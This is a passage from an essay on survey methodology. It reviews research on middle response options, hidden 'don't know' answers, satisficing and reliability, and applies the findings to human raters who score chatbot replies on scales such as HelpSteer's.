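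A more serious limitation is that the follow-up named only two of the six states. Respondents who were ambivalent or leaned slightly one way could say that neither description fitted, but they might instead have settled for "right in the middle" or "I don't really have an opinion". The study is therefore good evidence that hidden don't knows were common on these questions, but weak evidence that slight leans were rare.

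Sturgis and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas asked people who had chosen the middle whether they leaned one way. Grouping those who said yes with the people who had mild opinions made the measure less valid. The researchers concluded that people who place themselves in the middle belong there. But they tested only whether a middle answer can mean a slight lean, not whether it can mean a lack of opinion.

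Hidden don't knows are probably much rarer on familiar subjects. Sturgis and colleagues describe their three questions as limiting cases, not typical ones. In *Neither agree nor disagree*, Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024) studied personality questionnaires, where people answer about themselves. They concluded that most respondents used the neutral option as intended, though a minority seemed to use it to avoid answering, especially on sensitive questions. A rater judging whether a reply is clear is in a similar position to these respondents, but one judging whether the reply gives the right limit for storing rice may be closer to someone asked about nanotechnology.

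### Embarrassment or laziness?

Sturgis and colleagues argue that respondents give hidden "don't knows" to save face. Admitting ignorance to an interviewer is embarrassing, and "neither/nor" lets respondents avoid it without saying anything false. Someone with no opinion of the prime minister neither agrees nor disagrees that he is doing a good job.

Sturgis and colleagues had no direct measure of embarrassment, so they tested the idea using people's interest in politics. People who say they are interested presumably feel that they ought to have political opinions, so they should be keener to hide it when they don't have one. Satisficing theory seems to predict the reverse, because interested people are more motivated to answer carefully. The researchers therefore compared people who volunteered "don't know" with people who had hidden their lack of an opinion behind a middle answer.

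| Fairly or very interested in politics or science | Volunteered "don't know" | Hidden don't know |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 29.6% | 45.5% |
| GM foods | 24.0% | 36.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 31.7% | 37.9% |

As the face-saving account predicts, the people who hid their lack of opinion were more interested on all three questions, although the difference for nanotechnology could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

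But the comparison is a poor test of satisficing, because "don't know" is on Krosnick's list of satisficing strategies. An uninterested person can say "don't know" to get through the interview, knowing that the interviewer won't press her. A slightly more interested person might look at the card and pick an option that seems acceptable. Both could be saving effort, and the comparison would still show the second person as more interested.

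Sturgis and colleagues also considered that interested people may have been more willing to stick to the options on the card, which didn't include "don't know". In October 2008 they put the Commission and GM questions to 2,084 new respondents and added "don't know" to the card for a random half. On the Commission, 24.7 percent chose the middle without "don't know" on the card and 23.9 percent with it. On GM foods, the figures were 27.6 and 25.0 percent. Hidden don't knows fell by about two percentage points of all respondents on each question, which could be due to chance.

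This result supports the face-saving account, since people kept choosing the middle even when "don't know" was offered. It doesn't rule out satisficing, though. If "don't know" came last on the card, as it usually does, someone who read down the list and took the first acceptable option would reach "neither/nor" first.

It is also odd that people supposedly too embarrassed to say "don't know" admitted to the same interviewer, a moment later, that they had no opinion. The follow-up may have made this easier to admit by offering it as a normal answer. Or perhaps many of them were never hiding anything. They had no opinion, so "neither/nor" was true of them, and they explained this when asked what they meant.

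If people hid their don't knows mainly to save face in front of an interviewer, hidden don't knows should largely disappear when there is no interviewer. *Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales* (Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson, 2019) reports a web survey of 9,056 volunteers from a Swedish panel. The survey asked for opinions on proposals to increase the number of wolves in Sweden and to raise unemployment benefits. Anyone who chose the middle answer then explained why in an open text box.

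On wolves, 61 percent of these people gave only reasons that had nothing to do with a middle opinion, such as not knowing enough, having no opinion or finding the issue unimportant. Another 27 percent gave only reasons that fit one, which Lindgren and colleagues took to be ambivalence or wanting to keep things as they are. When the form included a don't-know option, the figures were 54 and 35 percent.

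Even the 35 percent may be too high. Someone who wants the number of wolves to stay the same has a reason to call an increase a bad proposal rather than "neither good nor bad".

In a second web survey in 2019, Lindgren and colleagues asked people to explain their answers whichever option they had chosen. On the wolf question without a don't-know option, 48 percent of those in the middle mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with at most 4 percent of those who chose any other option. A lack of knowledge therefore seems to be particular to middle answers, rather than something people plead out of modesty whenever they are asked to justify an opinion. Ambivalence was much rarer, at 5 percent of those in the middle. The coding for this second survey was still preliminary, though, and both surveys used people who had volunteered for a panel.

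So hidden don't knows occur even without an interviewer. People may still want to look informed to the researchers, or to themselves, but embarrassment would then have to affect answers given in private too. A simpler explanation for many of these answers is that "neither good nor bad" accurately describes the position of someone with no opinion. Face-saving may add to them in interviews, and low effort may add to them anywhere. An experiment could help separate these causes by randomly assigning people to answer with or without an interviewer and asking both groups the same follow-up question.

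Raters usually work alone at a screen, but they may still have reasons to hide a lack of knowledge. HelpSteer2's developers removed raters who often disagreed with the others. A rater who knows someone is checking her scores could reasonably worry about looking incompetent.

### The wording of the middle label

"Neither/nor" attracts hidden don't knows because it is true of people with no opinion. Many older survey questions instead had a middle option that stated a specific position. Sturgis and colleagues cite Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked Americans whether marijuana laws should become stricter, become less strict or stay as they were, and whether foreign aid was too high, too low or about right. Someone who has never thought about foreign aid can't truthfully say that the amount is about right.

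People can still choose a middle option with a substantive label when they have no opinion. Schuman and Presser suspected that some respondents did, because the option seemed less committal than the alternatives and easier to say than "don't know". Krosnick lists endorsing the status quo as a form of strong satisficing for much the same reason. A substantive label makes the middle option an inaccurate way to express "don't know", but it doesn't stop people from using it that way. People who read the options carefully, though, won't be confused about what it means.

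A third kind of label, common in German questionnaires, is *teils/teils*, or "partly/partly". It suits people who partly agree and partly disagree. *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* describes how hospital patients tested a German questionnaire with statements such as "Staff respect me as an individual". Some found this true of about half the staff, or about half the time, and chose the middle option, labelled "undecided". One patient objected that he had a clear opinion and wasn't undecided. The translators changed the label to "partly/partly" and heard no more complaints in the next round of testing.

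Höhne and Krebs tested the effect of this wording in an experiment with 1,641 people who answered on smartphones in Germany. Everyone responded to five statements about ambition, such as "I like being in competition with other people", on a unipolar scale from "agree strongly" to "agree not at all". The middle option was "agree moderately" for a random half and "partly/partly" for the others.

The share of people choosing the middle differed significantly on only one of the five statements, where 41 percent chose it when it was labeled "agree moderately" and 36 percent when it was labeled "partly/partly". Across all five statements, "partly/partly" produced slightly more agreement, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Answers were about equally consistent in both groups, with reliability scores of 0.80 and 0.81.

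Most respondents seem to have treated the two labels as equivalent. That is plausible for statements about oneself, since someone who likes competition in sport but not at work could describe this as agreeing partly or moderately. Höhne and Krebs didn't test "neither/nor", so their experiment gives no reason to think it would be equally harmless. They also cite a 2019 study by Natalja Menold, who found that answers became less reliable when the middle label didn't match the type of scale.

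The word "neutral" can mean different things to different people. In *Q methodology as an integrative approach*, a study of mathematics teachers' beliefs, one participant wished there had been a neutral option for statements they felt undecided about. Another took "neutral" to mean having no opinion, and would not have said that about any of the statements.

If the midpoint of a scale has no label, whoever analyses the data has to decide what a middle answer means. *Male Choice Hypothesis* criticises a series of psychology studies that labelled only points 1 and 5, in some cases as "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The researcher counted a 3 as agreement, along with 4 and 5, which increased the apparent support for his hypothesis. The paper argues that a 3 on such a scale normally means neutral. That is the more natural reading, but nobody asked the respondents what they meant, and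 some may have meant neither agreement nor neutrality.

### Do people read the middle as the typical case?

A rater could also enter a 3 because the rice answer seems about as good as chatbot answers usually are. Survey researchers use the phrase "middle means typical" for the idea that people take the middle option to stand for the usual case and place themselves relative to it.

*Examining the Link between the 'Middle Means Typical' Heuristic and Answer Behavior* (Stefkovics and Höhne, 2024) describes how Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad tested the heuristic in 2004 by moving the visual centre of a list of answers. Their scale had five options from "far too much" to "far too little", followed by "don't know" and "no opinion". When all seven options ran together in one list, the centre was "too little" instead of "about the right amount", and more people gave answers near "too little" than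 when a line or a space set the last two options apart. A later German eye-tracking study found mixed results, and the researchers concluded that only a few people, if any, use the heuristic.

Stefkovics and Höhne ran a larger test with 4,679 members of the German Internet Panel, which recruits from random samples of the population. Everyone rated four statements about their personality, such as "I tend to criticize others", using five scale options plus "don't know". The researchers randomly varied whether a gap separated "don't know" from the other options, and whether the scale was unipolar or bipolar.

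The gap made no detectable difference to the answers on any statement or on either kind of scale. At most 3 percent chose "don't know". But the experiment was not well suited to detecting the effect. With "don't know" added, the list had six options, and its visual centre fell between the third and the fourth, so no wrong option was in the centre for people to drift towards. Stefkovics and Höhne acknowledge this. The experiment also tested only the effect of position on the screen, and people could still think of the middle as typical because of what the scale means to them.

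The type of scale made a much bigger difference:

| Statement | Chose the middle, unipolar | Chose the middle, bipolar |
|---|---|---|
| I trust others easily, believe in the good in people | 30–33% | 16% |
| I have little artistic interest | 20–21% | 13–14% |
| I tend to criticize others | 41% | 25–27% |
| I have an active imagination, am fanciful | 21–23% | 13–14% |

People also answered the four statements a little faster on the unipolar scale, in about 56 seconds compared with 60. That could mean the scale is easier to understand, or that people thought less when using it.

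The middle option was worded "neither/nor" on the bipolar scale and "it depends" on the unipolar scale, which may explain much of the difference in the table. Almost anyone can say that whether they criticise others depends on the situation, without meaning that the statement applies to them moderately. Stefkovics and Höhne recommend "applies moderately" for future studies. They cite earlier experiments that also found more middle answers on unipolar scales, so the type of scale probably matters too, but we can't tell how much from their own figures.

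### The middle of a quality scale

On a unipolar quality scale, such as HelpSteer's for helpfulness, the middle is a grade, like a C on an essay, and not a neutral position. A rater who chooses it because the reply seemed "neither good nor bad" has misread the scale, even if she judged the reply carefully. A large number of middle ratings isn't evidence of satisficing, because many responses may be partially helpful.

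On some of these scales, the midpoint is a proper way to express ambivalence. The middle of HelpSteer's correctness scale, "a mix of correct and incorrect", fits a reply that gives a sound warning but a wrong limit. To rate the same reply for helpfulness, the rater still has to decide whether one dangerous error outweighs the good parts, and the midpoint may be far too high.

The midpoint's meaning changes most for a rater with no opinion. She can truthfully answer "neither/nor" on an opinion scale, but a 3 for correctness on the quality scale means that the reply is partly right, which she doesn't know. A careful rater might notice the problem, but she still has to guess if the form requires a number.

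The middle isn't always the safest guess. Suppose that she thinks every score from 1 to 5 is equally likely to be the right one, and that she wants to avoid large errors. If she enters 3, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{(-2)^2+(-1)^2+0^2+1^2+2^2}{5} = 2,$$

compared with 6 if she enters 1 or 5. But suppose she has noticed that 10 percent of replies deserve a 3, 40 percent a 4 and 50 percent a 5. Entering 3 now gives an expected squared error of 2.4, while entering 4 gives only 0.6. A rater who knows nothing about rice but a lot about chatbots should therefore enter a 4.

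This is also a version of "middle means typical", except that the typical score is no longer in the middle. If raters guess this way, the hidden "don't knows" will be among the most common scores, and a developer who checks only the 3s will miss them. The follow-up question that Sturgis and colleagues used would also have to go to raters who gave other scores, and it would have to ask whether they could judge the reply at all.

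## What changes when a middle category is offered

If a 3 can mean half a dozen things, a developer could remove it and make raters choose between a 2 and a 4. Pollsters were already testing this in the 1940s with split-ballot experiments, in which only half the respondents saw a middle category.

### How the answers shift

More people give a middle answer when the question offers one, and the increase can be very large. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) compared two series of experiments from 1980. In Stanley Presser and Schuman's experiments, offering a middle category raised its share by 10 to 20 percentage points. In the six tests reported in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980), the increase was 15 to 49 points.

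When a question left out the middle answer, respondents could still volunteer it, and interviewers recorded any such answers. A rater at a screen can't volunteer an answer that isn't on the form, so removing the midpoint (3) would push every rating that belongs there to one side or the other.

It is less obvious where the extra middle answers come from, but their source can change the balance between the two sides. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour a policy and 40 oppose it when there is no middle category. If a middle category attracts a fifth of each side, 48 people remain in favour and 32 against, so supporters still make up 60 percent of those who take a side. If it instead attracts 20 opponents and no supporters, supporters make up 75 percent.

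Presser and Schuman found that a middle category drew respondents from both sides about proportionately, as it had in earlier experiments by others. But the balance between the sides shifted in two of the three experiments in which Kalton and colleagues used three-point scales. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes similar shifts in experiments that George Bishop published in 1987, and a 1990 replication by mail whose results matched Presser and Schuman's. The effect may depend on the issue. If most supporters of a policy are lukewarm and its opponents are firm, a middle category will mainly attract supporters.

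Survey analysts often care less about the percentages than about comparisons, such as whether women favour a policy more than men. Schuman and Presser used the term "form-resistant correlation" for the assumption that such comparisons hold when the form of the question changes. This mostly seems true when a middle category is offered. Kalton and colleagues tested whether some social groups chose the middle category more than others and found few significant differences. Bishop found that some correlations with people's backgrounds changed, but only slightly and in no consistent direction. Kalton and Schuman still thought it dangerous to rely on the assumption uncritically.

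A developer might compare one chatbot that writes mostly middling answers with another that writes a mixture of excellent and terrible ones. Removing the middle category from the rating scale will change the first chatbot's ratings much more.

The effect may also differ between cultures. Si and Cullen (1998), in *Response Categories and Potential Cultural Bias*, found that cultural groups differed in how readily they chose the midpoint on a Western management questionnaire. When the scale had no midpoint, one group gave fewer central answers and its answers varied more. The extra variation isn't necessarily informative, because people who picked a side at random would also produce it.

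A more recent experiment used a scale that looks more like a rating form, with words only at the two ends. Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior*, asked students at an Austrian university 20 questions about student representation. One random group of 331 students had four options, from "very satisfied" to "not satisfied at all", and another group of 339 had a middle category as well. (Two further groups also had a don't-know option.) Students who had the middle category chose it for about 7 of the 20 questions. The table leaves those answers out and shows how the remaining ones were divided:

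| Questions about | Satisfied half, no middle offered | Satisfied half, middle offered | "Very satisfied", no middle offered | "Very satisfied", middle offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from the student union | 69% | 80% | 13% | 26% |
| Opportunities to take part in decisions | 54% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| The student union's engagement | 69% | 68% | 17% | 29% |

The differences between these two groups were statistically significant for the questions about support and engagement, but not for those about decisions. For engagement, the answers became more extreme, but the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied students hardly changed.

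Wetzelhütter predicted that students would give more positive answers when the middle category was missing, and considers the prediction confirmed. But on the questions about support, satisfaction was lower without the middle category.

The comparison also has a selection problem, because the engagement figures cover only students who gave a non-middle answer to at least 10 of the 13 questions. This included 264 of the 331 students who weren't offered a middle category, but only 88 of the 339 who were. Those 88 rarely chose the middle even though they could, and may simply have had stronger opinions than the 264.

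### Why these experiments can't reveal the cause

Even a flawless split-ballot experiment doesn't show why people choose the middle. Suppose opinions on a policy follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 is exactly neutral. People between −0.3 and 0.3 hold a neutral position and choose the middle category if it is offered. If it isn't, they choose the side of 0 that their opinion falls on.

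In a second hypothetical population with the same bell curve, nobody considers themselves neutral. Everyone could say which side they are on, but 23.1 percent of the people on each side choose the middle category to save effort when it is offered. Without that category, these people report their side.

| | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No middle offered, either population | 42.1% | – | 57.9% |
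| Middle offered, some people neutral | 30.9% | 23.1% | 46.0% |
| Middle offered, nobody neutral | 32.4% | 23.1% | 44.5% |

In the first population, the middle category lets people report their views accurately, while in the second, almost a quarter of people choose it instead of reporting their views. Yet the results are almost the same. The only difference is that positive answers make up 59.9 percent of the non-middle answers in the first population and 57.9 percent in the second. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this two-point difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 11,600 people in each half of the experiment.

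A larger sample wouldn't settle the matter anyway. If people on the negative side of the second population were slightly lazier, and 26.6 percent of them chose the middle against 20.6 percent of those on the positive side, the result would be 30.9 percent negative, 23.1 percent middle and 46.0 percent positive, exactly as in the first population. A shift in the balance between negative and positive answers is therefore no better evidence of the cause than the growth of the middle.

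Real data are harder still to interpret because there are more than two possible causes, as some middle answers are hidden don't knows. When Schuman and Presser offered a middle category, the share of people answering "don't know" fell by about two points on average, which could be due to chance. Sturgis and colleagues expect a larger drop with "neither/nor" than with the substantive labels used in these early experiments. But the drop is a poor count of hidden don't knows, because people with no opinion may pick a side at random when there is no middle category. If they switch to the middle when it is offered, they will seem to have come from the two sides rather than from "don't know".

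Others may choose the middle because they don't understand the question. Velez and Ashworth (2007), in *The Impact of Item Readability on the Endorsement of the Midpoint Response*, analysed 115 items from surveys of employees at an American financial company. The items were about the employees' own jobs, so nearly everyone should have had an opinion, yet the midpoint got 19 percent of the answers on average. Employees chose it more often on items that required a higher reading level (a correlation of 0.25) and on items that a panel of experts considered less clear (0.26). Each correlation accounts for only about 6 or 7 percent of the variation between items in how often the midpoint was chosen. Velez and Ashworth acknowledge that they can't show the wording was the cause. Even if it was, a hard question may have confused people, or they may have been unwilling to work it out.

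Satisficing theory predicts that the middle category will mostly attract people with less ability or motivation. Kalton and colleagues' tests found few differences between social groups in who moved to the middle, which is weak, indirect evidence against the theory. But social groups are a crude proxy for effort, and splitting a sample into groups makes real differences harder to detect.

Researchers who compare two forms of an opinion question also lack an outside standard for which is better. Kalton and Schuman point out that only factual questions have a true answer that researchers could in principle look up. Developers who ask about correctness can have such a standard. For example, they could have a food scientist establish how long cooked rice keeps, then see which form gives ratings closer to the expert's.

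### Reliability and validity

Researchers who study opinions have to rely on statistical measures of quality instead. Reliability has a precise definition for this purpose. Each answer $y$ is the sum of the person's true position $\tau$ and a random error $\varepsilon$, and reliability is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from true positions:

$$y = \tau + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_\tau}{\sigma^2_y}$$

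The best experimental evidence favours a middle category. O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic (2000), in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, analysed an experiment in the 1992 Eurobarometer, a survey of public opinion in Europe, in which people agreed or disagreed with statements about science and technology. To test whether a middle category improves measurement or just lets people avoid the effort of choosing a side, they estimated how much of the variation in answers reflected a shared underlying attitude and how much was random error. Offering a middle category reduced random error and left validity unchanged, so they recommend including one. It also did not affect people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

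Comparisons of existing survey questions are less favourable. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five American surveys with three interviews per respondent. Three interviews are needed because two are not enough to tell whether someone whose answers differ was careless or changed her mind.

If reliability $\rho$ is the same each time, the correlation between the answers in the first two interviews is $r_{12} = \rho s_{12}$, where $s_{12}$ is the correlation between people's true positions on those two occasions. Similarly, $r_{23} = \rho s_{23}$. If the only link between people's first and last positions is through the one in between, then $r_{13} = \rho s_{12} s_{23}$, and the changes of mind cancel out:

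$$\frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}} = \frac{\rho s_{12}\cdot\rho s_{23}}{\rho s_{12}s_{23}} = \rho$$

For example, if the answers correlate at 0.56 from each interview to the next and at 0.448 between the first and the last, reliability is 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.448 = 0.70. The method doesn't work if people remember their earlier answers and repeat them. This probably happened to some extent, since average reliability was 0.72 in the surveys with about two months between interviews and 0.51 in those with two years.

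Alwin and Krosnick found that three-point scales were less reliable than two-point and four-point ones, and that five-point agree–disagree scales were no more reliable than four-point rating scales. They had expected a middle category to improve reliability, because without one, people with no leaning would have to choose a side at random. In later analyses summarised by Sturgis and colleagues, Alwin again found three-point scales less reliable than two-point ones, and five-point scales about as reliable as four-point ones. He attributed the lower reliability of three-point scales to uncertainty about what the middle category means.

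These results differ from the Eurobarometer's partly because Alwin and Krosnick were comparing different questions. Reliability ranged by topic from 0.48 for questions about people's political influence to 0.72 for ratings of candidates, and some topics tended to come with particular scales. Alwin and Krosnick adjusted for topic where they could but couldn't fully separate its effect from the scale's. The Eurobarometer researchers compared answers with and without a middle category within a single experiment, so their results are better evidence about the middle category itself.

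Adding a middle category also makes a scale longer, and longer scales tend to be more reliable up to a point. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity* reports simulated surveys with two to nine options. Both reliability and validity rose with the number of options, and the best results came with four to seven. A five-point scale may therefore perform better than a four-point one just because it has more points.

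The weakness of three-point scales is puzzling, because a third option should increase reliability if people always draw the boundaries of the middle in the same place. Suppose people's feelings about a policy are normally distributed around neutral, and their feelings on two occasions correlate at 0.70. If they can only answer "for" or "against", their answers will correlate at 0.49. If everyone within 0.3 standard deviations of neutral chooses a middle option instead, the correlation rises to 0.58.

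When a middle category is added to a two-option question, respondents must decide not only which side they are on but also how slight a leaning still counts as "neither", and they may decide differently next time. This is probably less of a problem on a five-point scale, because someone with a slight leaning can choose the mild option next to the middle.

Reliability also can't show whether people who choose the middle category are satisficing. Suppose that 80 of 100 people hold firm opinions, evenly divided between for (+1) and against (−1), and the other 20 choose the middle (0) every time. Everyone answers consistently, so reliability, measured as the correlation between two interviews, is 1. Whether the middle category has helped depends on why the 20 choose it. If they have no opinion and would otherwise toss a coin at each interview, removing the middle would add noise and lower reliability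 to 0.80. But if they do have opinions, evenly divided, and can't be bothered to give them, reliability would be 1 with or without the middle. Offering the middle would then hide 20 opinions and lower the correlation between people's answers and their real opinions from 1 to 0.89.

Alwin and Krosnick noted that people without an attitude might satisfice by choosing the midpoint, and do so reliably. The Eurobarometer finding that validity didn't change is therefore important, because it suggests that the middle category didn't hide many opinions. But it didn't reveal any either, and a reduction in random error should normally strengthen the correlations with other answers.

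### Asking people in the middle which way they lean

If some of the people who choose the middle have a leaning, a researcher could keep the category and ask them about it. Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, tested this with four American surveys. Respondents first chose among three options, such as approving, disapproving, or neither approving nor disapproving of President Bush's performance. Those who took a side then said how strongly they felt. Those in the middle said whether they leaned towards approving, towards disapproving, or neither way.

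The researchers measured validity by how well the resulting scale predicted answers to related questions. People who approve of Bush would be expected to want more military spending, so one survey asked how many dollars the government should have spent on the military. With both answers converted to a range from 0 to 1, moving from disapproval to approval was associated with an increase of 0.206 in desired spending when respondents got no follow-up question. If the follow-ups uncover real differences in opinion, adding them should raise this figure.

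| Survey | Respondents | Change in validity from asking how strongly people feel | Further change from asking the middle which way they lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, internet | 881 | +0.037 | −0.008 (p = 0.25) |
| 2006–07, telephone | 675 | +0.097 | −0.024 (p = 0.004) |
| 1989, telephone | 614 | +0.051 | −0.011 (p = 0.35) |
| 1990, face to face | 1,980 | +0.027 | −0.010 (p = 0.41) |

Asking people how strongly they felt improved validity in every survey, but asking those who chose the midpoint which way they leaned improved it in none and significantly reduced it in one. In the internet survey, the questions on three attitudes took 56.6 seconds on average with the leaning question and 48.3 without it.

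Malhotra and colleagues suspected that the wording of the middle option might matter. The two later surveys used exact wording, such as "neither increased nor decreased", so people with a slight leaning may have avoided it. The two earlier surveys used vaguer wording, such as spending "about the same amount", which should have attracted more people with a leaning. The follow-up question didn't help in the earlier surveys either.

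The evidence that grouping the leaners with people of mild opinions harms validity is weak. The decline in validity was borderline significant in 1989 (p = 0.07) and far from significant in both later surveys. In the paper's advance online version, the 1990 figures match those for the 2006–07 telephone survey to six decimal places, so the 1990 figures are probably a copying error. The safer conclusion is that moving the leaners out of the middle does not improve validity.

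Even asking people who chose the middle which way they lean doesn't prove that they belong there. Someone who chose it to save effort can save effort again by saying she doesn't lean either way, and her answers will then look the same as those of someone with a neutral position. The follow-up can therefore detect only those satisficers who are willing to think harder when asked a second time.

Asking about leanings is useful for at least one subject, party identification. American surveys often ask people whether they are Republicans, Democrats or independents, and then ask the independents which party they feel closer to. Malhotra and colleagues cite research showing that independents who name a party vote almost exactly like its less committed supporters. They suggest that party identification is different because it combines attitudes towards two parties with a person's wish to be independent.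 They limit their own recommendation to attitudes towards a single thing, measured on a scale from negative to positive.

Sturgis and colleagues object that the follow-up question also misses the hidden don't knows, because people with no opinion don't lean either way. This may have mattered little for Bush, about whom most Americans had a view, but it would matter more on a subject like nanotechnology. For example, a form could ask every rater who gives the rice answer a 3 whether it is closer to a 2 or a 4. A rater who has checked the facts and judged the answer to be exactly in the middle would say "neither", but so might one who has no idea how long rice keeps.

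## Whether to offer a "don't know" option

A form could also let the rater say outright that she has no idea how long rice keeps. Survey researchers have disagreed for decades about whether a don't-know option improves the data. The argument for offering one runs as follows:

1. On many questions, some people have no opinion.
2. If the form has no don't-know option, many of them will pick an answer anyway.
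3. Those answers say nothing about anyone's opinion, so they add noise and may bias the results.
4. If the form has the option, these people will take it, and few others will.

The argument against it starts from a different view of who takes the option:

1. Many people who answer "don't know" have an opinion, or could easily work one out.
2. They choose "don't know" because it saves them the effort, which makes it a form of strong satisficing.
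3. Without the option, they would make the effort and report what they think.
4. People who really have no opinion are too few to do much harm by guessing.

Both arguments can be partly right, because a "don't know" option can attract both people with no opinion and people who have one but can't be bothered to report it. The disagreement is about how many people are in each group, which may vary by question.

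### Do people invent opinions?

The classic evidence for the first argument comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse. It used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, and people changed sides on it remarkably often. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1960 answers should have resembled those from 1958 more than those from 1956, but the resemblance was about the same. Converse inferred that a minority had fixed opinions and the rest answered as if tossing a coin. Answers from people who hold no opinion are called non-attitudes.

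Suppose 40 percent of people hold fixed opinions, evenly divided between two sides, and everyone else picks a side at random at each interview. The answers from any two interviews will correlate at 0.40, however many years apart they are. The correlation would be the same if everyone had a fixed opinion but reported the wrong side 18 percent of the time, since (1 − 2 × 0.184)² = 0.40. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability Converse had found. We can't determine from unstable answers alone whether Achen or Converse was right.

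Fictitious issues avoid this problem, because nobody can hold an opinion about a law that doesn't exist. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing a made-up law, the "Public Affairs Act of 1975". About a third gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't offer a "don't know" option. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Schuman and Presser got a similar result with a real but obscure bill, the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. About 30 percent gave an opinion on it.

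Schuman and Presser concluded that people often guess what such a law is about from its name and then answer sensibly about the law they imagined. Their answers therefore aren't random and may reflect a general view of farmers or of the government, but they don't measure support for the bill. A rater who knows nothing about food safety could similarly score the rice answer on how authoritative it sounds.

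These experiments show that some people will give opinions on subjects they know nothing about. The experiments can't show how often this happens on ordinary questions, because the researchers picked subjects that almost nobody could know about. Most people still didn't invent an opinion, but in an interview they could say "don't know" without being offered it.

### The experiments of Krosnick and colleagues

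Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) made the most influential case against the option in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. They analysed nine experiments in three large household surveys, conducted face to face and by telephone around 1990. In each experiment, some people got a question with a no-opinion option and others got the same question without it.

The researchers found that the "don't know" option was most popular among people with the least education, among those who answered secretly instead of telling the interviewer, among those who put little effort into answering, and on questions late in the survey. Satisficing theory roughly predicts this pattern, since these people should be less able or less motivated to do the work of answering.

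Some of these patterns have another explanation, though. People with less education may have fewer opinions on public policy to report. People answering in secret may make less effort because nobody is watching, but they may also be less embarrassed to admit that they don't know. The pattern for late questions is better evidence of satisficing, because people don't lose their opinions as an interview goes on, although late questions could also be harder.

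Krosnick and colleagues then tested whether leaving out the "don't know" option made answers worse, partly by measuring how consistent they were over time. People who answer at random in each interview weaken the correlation between the two sets of answers, so if the first argument is right, answers should be less consistent when the option is missing.

In the other test, random groups got versions of a question that differed in a way that should matter to anyone with a considered opinion. For example, a researcher could tell half the respondents that a policy would cost them little and the other half that it would cost them a lot. If the higher cost lowers support among people with real opinions from 70 to 40 percent, the gap is 30 points. If a fifth of the respondents toss a coin whatever the cost, the gap shrinks to 24 points. Non-attitudes should therefore make answers less responsive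 to the change.

Answers given without a no-opinion option were no worse on either test. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may not improve the data and may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions.

These tests compared the same questions with and without the option, so they are better evidence than comparisons of different questions. In 1984, Frank Andrews compared different questions and found the opposite, that those with an explicit don't-know option had higher validity and less random error. But those questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

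Still, the tests measure the average quality of all the answers, so a small number of guesses would barely affect the results. Checking consistency over time also can't identify people who guess the same way twice, for instance because they dislike anything that sounds like regulation. And in an interview, people with no opinion can volunteer "don't know" even if nobody offers it, so some non-attitudes had probably been removed from both groups.

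### A challenge from online surveys

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested whether the advice against don't-know options still holds for web surveys, where people can give only the answers on the screen. In late 2022 they surveyed 4,810 American adults from the online panel Prolific, which matched the sample to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. They asked participants whether they supported or opposed each of eight policies, ranging from abortion to the estate tax. A random half saw "don't know" as the last option, and everyone could skip any question. The researchers publicly registered their plan in advance.

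Without the don't-know option, people left 10 of 19,240 questions unanswered. With it, they answered "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times, or 15 percent of the time. The share answering "don't know" was 38.5 percent for the estate tax, 20 percent for a cut in capital gains tax, and between about 6 and 13 percent for the other issues. People who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics chose "don't know" about twice as often as those who correctly answered four or five.

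Elkjær and Wlezien acknowledge that none of this settles the debate, because satisficing theory also predicts more "don't know" answers on hard questions and from people with less ability. They therefore made two predictions that they thought followed only from the non-attitude argument.

The first prediction was that people would be surer of their answers when the form had a "don't know" option, because those with no opinion would choose it. Confidence was higher, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. But this test can't separate the two theories very well. People with weak opinions have to work harder to report them, so they are more likely to choose "don't know" to avoid the effort. If they do, average confidence among the remaining respondents rises, even though the people who chose "don't know" had opinions.

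The second prediction was that offering a "don't know" option would move the balance of opinion away from 50 percent. If people without opinions pick a side at random, half of them will support any policy, so forcing them to answer will pull the result towards 50 percent. On average over the eight issues, the option moved the balance by 1 percentage point in the predicted direction, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The largest shift was 3 points, on vaccine mandates (p = 0.04), but one such result among eight issues is not very surprising.

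The shifts were larger among the 18 percent of participants who knew least about politics:

| Issue | Shift away from 50–50 among the least informed |
|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10 points (p = 0.019) |
| Abortion | 7.2 points (p = 0.012) |
| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 points (p = 0.023) |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 points (p = 0.096) |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 points (p = 0.21) |
| Capital gains tax, border security, vaccine mandates | none in the predicted direction |

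The "don't know" option made almost no difference among the best informed on the first five issues. Three significant results out of eight are more than chance would normally produce, so the option probably changed what the least informed group appeared to think. On the infrastructure bill and abortion, it reversed which of the two groups seemed more supportive.

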